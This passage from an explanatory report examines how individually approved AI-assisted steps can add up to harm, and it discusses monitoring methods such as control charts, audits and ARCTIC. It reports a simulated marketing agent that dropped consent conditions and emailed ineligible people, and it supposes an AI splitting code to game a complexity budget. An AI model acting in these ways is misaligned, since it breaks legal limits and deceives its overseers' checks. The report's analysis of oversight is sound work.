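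If reviewers submitted such reviews unchanged, the chairs would learn less and less about the papers from the scores. Nobody could detect this from one review, because a 6 for a decent paper looks the same whether or not the model would also have given a 6 to a poor one.

ICLR's own use of AI had a different result. In a randomised trial covering 22,467 reviews for the 2025 conference, the organisers had a language model comment on reviews that people had already written. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that the feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases, that reviewers revised their reviews 26.6% of the time and that acceptance rates did not change. Acceptance rates may have stayed the same because the model did not propose scores. The organisers also chose to introduce the tool and compared acceptance rates afterwards, whereas in 2024 reviewers had started using AI on their own and it took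 outside researchers to find the difference.

### The range of topics that scientists study

Supervisors, funders and referees approve research projects one at a time, and nobody approves the range of topics that a field covers. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined whether that range is narrower in research that uses AI (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024, accepted by *Nature*). Most of the AI in their data is older methods for analysing data, such as image-recognition networks. These do not propose steps for a person to approve, so the study is relevant to step approval only by analogy.

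They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI-based research from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and first led a project 1.37 years sooner.

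To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on similar subjects. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers from the same field and measured how widely the numbers in each sample spread. The typical spread of the AI samples was 4.63% smaller. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

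The narrowing does not show up in individual papers. An AI paper and the papers that cited it together covered slightly more ground than a non-AI paper and the papers that cited it. A referee who wondered whether one AI paper would open up new questions would have had no reason to object. But papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often, so many researchers were apparently working around the same popular results without building on each other's work.

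Hao and colleagues found that AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful. A scientist who picks a problem with plenty of data makes a sensible choice, as Kahn's travellers did when they took the bus. If enough scientists do the same, questions with little data get less attention, even though nobody has judged them less important.

The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper and doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers are under one per cent of the total, so if they added to other research instead of replacing it, the fields could be as broad as ever. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences, and their results for generative AI are preliminary.

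*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and to receive more citations. Individual papers can improve in these ways while science as a whole narrows, just as the short stories written with AI ideas were each more creative but also more alike. No single scientist would notice or intend the narrowing, but it may not be harmful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated attention can help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner.

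### Correct emails to the wrong people

Voroshilov's simulated asset manager has the most definite harm of these cases, although no real client received an email. In the worst run, the agent wrote to 220 people, and 131 of them had not demonstrably consented to marketing. In Hong Kong, using personal data for direct marketing without consent can bring up to three years in prison. (The paper's summary says that 94% had not demonstrably consented, but that is the share who were ineligible for any reason.)

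No person approved those emails. A compliance officer who saw only their text would have had no reason to refuse any of them, but with the recipients' records she could have refused the ones addressed to ineligible people. The size of the mailing alone might have alarmed her, since only 14 people qualified.

She would have had an even better chance to stop the mailing earlier, when the agent searched the contact database for recipients. Each search listed the conditions a contact had to meet. When the agent dropped the condition about consent or the one about investor status, it did so in a single search that anyone could read. In the runs with vague instructions, it made such a search every time. Someone who approved the searches could have stopped the mailing from that search alone, provided she knew who was supposed to receive it. The failure came less from many sound steps adding up than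 from nobody checking that search.

The condition the agent dropped depended on the firm's records. With one set of contacts, dropping the investor condition raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94, so the agent dropped it and kept the consent condition. With another set, dropping the investor condition would have produced only 19 candidates, and the agent dropped the consent condition instead in all fifteen runs. An approver who had learned at one firm to watch the investor condition could therefore miss the problem at another.

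The firm did not intend the outcome, but its manager pushed for more recipients in six messages, none of which permitted ineligible ones. Under the same pressure, an agent whose instructions named the three conditions still wrote to ineligible people in four of fifteen runs, compared with thirteen when the instructions omitted the conditions. Voroshilov points out that Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review AI output in high-risk uses. A firm could follow that rule by reading every email and still break the law on consent.

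### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the press reported that AI-assisted changes appeared to have gone wrong at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that four high-severity incidents hit the company's retail website in one week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that line had disappeared by the time engineers met to discuss it. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

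Amazon denied most of this on its website. It said the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said it had introduced no new approval rule. A spokesperson repeated the main points for IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed the six-hour disruption on a faulty code deployment, which fits the denial if people wrote the code.

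Amazon has an interest in defending its AI tools, and the reporters relied on internal documents that outsiders cannot check. But even if the press account were entirely accurate, it would provide little evidence of what approved steps add up to. An outage is sudden and is often caused by one faulty change that a reviewer could in principle have caught. Drift would look more like a website that became slightly harder to repair every month. In the case that Amazon admits, a person followed incorrect advice from an AI tool, so the step itself was bad.

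Four incidents in a week may also be bad luck. Amazon has not published how often its website has incidents this severe. If they happened independently and averaged one a week, a week with four or more would happen about once a year.

In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked AI tools to outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption the previous December and blamed a user's mistake in setting access permissions. The Stack quotes an Amazon employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which would mean nobody approved its steps.

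The retail outages were visible, unwanted and plainly harmful, but there is no public evidence that they came from many small changes rather than a few bad ones. The deleted line is the most relevant part of the story because it described a pattern going back months, which is a claim about the combined effect of many changes. Testing that claim would require the incident rates for AI-assisted and other changes over the same months, and Amazon has published neither.

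## Checks that look at many actions together

Researchers found the extra complexity in the Cursor projects and the higher scores at the machine-learning conference only by pooling thousands of records afterwards. An organisation can pool its own records sooner, while it can still change course. It can also inspect the combined result of the steps it approved, or question the people who approved them.

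### A running total of small shortfalls

The insurer's auditor needed 19,600 files to detect the two per cent lean in a single test. If she ran such a test on each day's files, she would get about a dozen false alarms a year, because each test has a one-in-twenty chance of raising one. A *control chart* avoids this by tracking a measurement over time and raising an alarm only when it moves further from its usual level than chance would readily explain.

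In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a version that suits small, lasting shifts, now known as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). Each day the auditor works out x, the number of standard errors by which the day's average payment falls below the average from before the AI system arrived. She then updates a running total S,

S = max(0, S + x − k),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift she wants to catch. Subtracting it stops ordinary variation from building up, and the zero stops a run of generous days from hiding a later shortfall.

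With 4,000 files a day and a standard deviation of £3,000, the standard error of the daily average is about £47. The £60 lean therefore moves the average value of x from 0 to about 1.26. With k = 0.63 and h = 4, the first seven days after the lean appeared might look like this:

| Day | x | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.68 |
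| 6 | 1.7 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 4.72 (alarm) |

A standard approximation gives an average of about seven working days before the alarm, and about one false alarm every three years. An older rule, which raises an alarm only when a single day is three standard errors out of line, has a similar false-alarm rate but would take about 24 days to detect the lean. If the auditor also ran a chart for payments that were too high, the two charts together would give a false alarm about every 20 months.

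These figures assume that claims are independent, but a hard frost makes them rise together. With a correlation of 0.01 between files, the daily average would vary about six times as much as the chart assumes, and the chart would raise an alarm every few days whatever the AI system did. The auditor could reset the chart to bring false alarms back to one in three years, but the chart would then take about five months to catch the lean.

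Weather doesn't affect a chart of re-priced claims, because the chart compares two prices for the same claim. Suppose the second assessor prices 20 of each day's claims without seeing the drafts, and the chart tracks the average gap between the two prices. If ordinary disagreement is still £300, the chart detects the lean in about 12 working days, at the same false-alarm rate.

Either chart needs a baseline from before the AI system was introduced. If the auditor sets the baseline a month afterwards, the two per cent is already in the average and the chart won't flag it. If she resets the baseline every January, a lean that grows slowly may never trigger an alarm. An insurer with no usable old figures could have clerks handle a random twentieth of claims without drafts. The same weather would affect both groups, but the chart would need about 70 working days to detect the lean because the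 group without drafts is small and claims vary so much.

The chart also detects drift only in what it measures. The average would not move if the AI system paid half of the claimants £60 less and the other half £60 more, or if refusal letters became harder to understand. And if managers earn bonuses when the chart shows no drift, they can offset underpayments on larger claims by slightly overpaying easy ones.

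When an alarm goes off, somebody with the authority to act has to find out whether the cause is the AI system, the weather or a policy that the board approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate that can stop the work. A chart whose alarms go to an inbox is also only advisory. Factories have long used control charts, but the case for using them on a stream of AI drafts that people approve rests mainly on arithmetic like this, not on trials.

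### Hiring decisions that fail as a group

Suppose an employer's recruiters approve an AI system's recommendations and invite 60% of male applicants but only 45% of female applicants to an interview. The women's selection rate is then 75% of the men's (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Under American federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of *adverse impact*. An employer with such a result can be required to show that its selection method is job-related.

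Each rejection may have a sensible reason, such as a missing certificate or a gap in employment, but a reason that applies to everyone can still exclude one group more often. Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026) explains that American law still allows challenges to employment practices because of their overall effect on protected groups. The four-fifths rule checks for such an effect by comparing groups' selection rates, which no recruiter could do from one application.

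The ratio is a crude measure. With 20 men and 20 women, rates of 60% and 45% differ by three people, which chance would often produce. With 4,000 of each, rates of 50% and 41% pass the rule, since the ratio is 0.82, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. The result also depends on whether approvals or refusals are counted. If the insurer paid 98% of claims from one group and 94% from another, the ratio of payment rates would be 0.96, but the second group would be refused three times as often.

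On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, sent the White House a final rule that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, probably including the guidance on adverse impact. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC expected to finish in November and the rule to take effect in January 2027. The guidelines generally continue to apply to private employers until the rule takes effect.

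The liability comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the EEOC cannot repeal. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that rescinding the guidelines would remove employers' safe harbour for validated tests but not the liability. Enforcement will probably depend on private lawsuits, though. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the agency will issue letters that let complainants sue instead of pursuing such cases itself. The Justice Department went further in June 2026, arguing that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Act insofar as they base liability on unequal effects alone.

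A separate EEOC proposal, at an earlier stage, may matter more for aggregate checks. It would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data that permit analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Nobody can calculate a selection ratio without those records, even if the law still allows lawsuits based on one.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools for bias each year. Employers must publish the selection ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It covers a tool only if its output replaces a person's judgement or largely determines the decision. An employer whose recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than other factors may therefore fall outside the law, even though the same bias in the scores could add up across thousands of decisions.

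### Audits that go out of date

New York's annual audit assumes that a tool behaves much the same for a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested that assumption with language models that decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in their names and universities. Models from five companies made 248,400 decisions between September 2025 and October 2026. The study is direct evidence about how long an audit stays accurate, but only indirect evidence about approved actions, because no person approved the decisions.

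Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round. This preference might be defensible, since education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini uses it only because it is large enough to track. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth still had the same name and received identical prompts, but its preference for these founders had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

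An employer that relied on the first audit would have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. It might also have had no warning of a model change. Facchini found that providers' notice periods for changing or retiring models ranged from none to six months, and that providers failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked.

The evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same comes from a single model, and Facchini wrote the final hypotheses about it after seeing the data. The retirements are easier to establish because providers document them. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and that every response identify the version that produced it. The insurer could do this by storing the version with each draft and running a fixed set of old claims through every new version.

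### Rules and budgets for a codebase

Software teams can test the whole program after each change. Jarmak notes that neither the coding agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system in a large organisation's codebase, so any evidence about it has to come from the tools around them.

An architecture rule is one such tool. Suppose the part of the insurer's software that writes letters uses the part that checks policies, which in turn uses the part that sets deadlines. A change then makes the deadline code call a date-formatting routine in the letter code. The new line is correct and easy to read, but now each of the three parts depends on the other two, directly or indirectly, and nobody can safely change one alone. A program can list every dependency, look for loops and block any change that creates one. "No loops" is then an invariant, as long as no change bypasses the test.

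Many old codebases already contain loops. A team can count them, say 150, and refuse any change that raises the count. This is a budget against a fixed baseline, like the 10% limit on a program's total slowdown. The program can still change, but somebody has to decide whether to allow the 151st loop. If the team raises the limit by one whenever a change hits it, the baseline is no longer fixed, so the team should record who raised the limit and compare the total with the original 150.

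A budget also changes what people and AI systems try to achieve. In the earlier erosion example, four new cases brought the insurer's deadline function to twelve paths, above the cutoff of ten. An AI system could bring the erosion score back to zero by splitting the function into two, with seven and six paths. The code would be no simpler, because a programmer would still have to read both functions together to understand the deadlines. A limit on duplicated code or on the number of dependencies might catch this kind of split, but each added measure can also become a target.

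Rules and budgets take little effort for a team to run, and it is easy to see how they work. Evidence that they keep a program maintainable for years is harder to find, because teams that write such rules probably also refactor more and have more experienced owners. Rules also cover only the faults that someone thought to forbid, and the old telephone switch had problems partly because its designers did not foresee mobile phones.

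### Asking people to explain what they approved

A program can satisfy every rule even if nobody on the team understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An auditor chooses and studies a piece of work, which may contain hundreds of approved changes, then calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, they have to explain how the work is designed, how it behaves, how it fails and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer the questions.

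The standard applies to the group, so at least one person has to understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field knows. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release. Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to carry no penalties for individuals, because penalties would give people a reason to hide what they do not know.

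If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.1, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. With f = 0.05, the same chance requires 45 audits. So 22 audits could find no failures even if poor understanding were fairly common, though auditors could improve their chances of finding one by choosing work that received little human review.

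Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two outside auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is about 45 auditor hours for each piece of work. One measure of success would be at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it would not show whether staff understood their work or the audit was unable to detect gaps.

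The best evidence in favour is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Regulators also test the knowledge of nuclear operators and pilots, though the principles of the systems they run are better understood.

OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. An evaluator who depends on a company for access or income may also hesitate to fail it. For the insurer, 45 hours per audit would be hard to justify, but in a shorter version the auditor could ask a claims manager to explain why average payments had changed since last year. The question has to concern the total, because each clerk could explain her own refusals perfectly without anyone knowing about the two per cent.

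### Comparing a change with its purpose

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a tool Meta built to check whether an AI agent did what the programmer wanted. One language model infers the purpose of a change from the programmer's conversation with the agent and from related plans and descriptions. Another model sees only the code and describes what it does. The tool then compares the two accounts and scores the gap from 0 to 100. Maddila and colleagues call this gap "drift", although it concerns a single change and not a trend.

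The tool infers purposes fairly well. In a test on 121 changes, 88% of the purposes it listed matched those a researcher had written down. In another test, it sorted 118 changes into five categories and agreed with human judges on 64% of them. Most of its mistakes were off by one category. It was much better at recognising very good and very bad matches than the ones in between.

Between two versions of a change, programmers who saw the score reduced the gap by 5.76 points more than those who did not. The result is borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The programmers also chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score. Since the tool both advised them and measured their improvement, some may have fixed only what it detects.

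Another part of the tool, Spotlight, points reviewers to the riskiest places in a change. If the gap is small and Spotlight finds nothing, the programmer can declare the change correct and add it to the codebase without a colleague approving it first. But among 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem, Spotlight signalled that something needed a comment in only 58%, so a lack of findings is weak evidence that a change is sound. Its top five findings included the actual location of a problem in about 10% of these changes.

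Since the launch, Meta's programmers have reverted 0.33% of these self-reviewed changes, against 0.17% of ordinary ones. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early version and report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change. They do not say how many changes were self-reviewed. If there were a thousand, the difference would be about three reverts instead of two, and it would take several thousand to measure a difference of this size reliably. Still, the tool selected these changes because they looked safe, so one would expect a lower revert rate than for ordinary changes.

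The comparison also covers one change at a time. All 4,000 of the insurer's daily drafts could match the clerks' instructions perfectly and still be two per cent low. The scoring deliberately ignores unrequested additions if they are harmless or useful, which is sensible for one change but misses the combined effect of a thousand small additions. Spotlight also bases its priorities on comments that programmers had acted on, and only 3.6% of those were about high-level design. It may therefore overlook architecture, as the reviewers tended to do.

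A team could use the same method on a larger scale by having a model summarise a month of changes together and comparing the summary with the team's plan. Maddila and colleagues did not test this. The summary could also leave out the small, repeated tendencies that the team needs to see, so the comparison would work best alongside measurements that do not depend on a model.

### Oversight and monitoring in European law

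The European Union's AI Act treats supervision of single decisions and monitoring over time as separate duties. Article 14 requires the makers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Bodkin and colleagues note that the people in charge must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, but that the Act does not say precisely how well. They must also be able to stop the system and to disregard or override its output. Good step-by-step approval could satisfy many of these requirements.

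Article 72 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act. This *post-market monitoring* is much closer to an aggregate check. A provider could also detect patterns that its individual customers cannot. An employer with 20 male and 20 female applicants can learn little from rates of 60% and 45%, but a provider that pooled data from 100 such employers would have 2,000 of each and could be confident that the gap was not due to chance.

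The weakness is that the provider writes its own monitoring plan and so decides what to measure. The provider also depends on customers for data about final decisions, and some relevant changes happen on the customer's side, such as when recruiters begin to accept recommendations without reading them. If the provider builds its product on another company's language model, that model may change too, as Facchini found. A monitoring plan that records the model version and repeats a fixed test after every change would deal with part of this.

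Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. So there is no record of whether monitoring under Article 72 detects drift that human oversight under Article 14 misses. The insurer's water-damage system would probably fall outside both duties, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.
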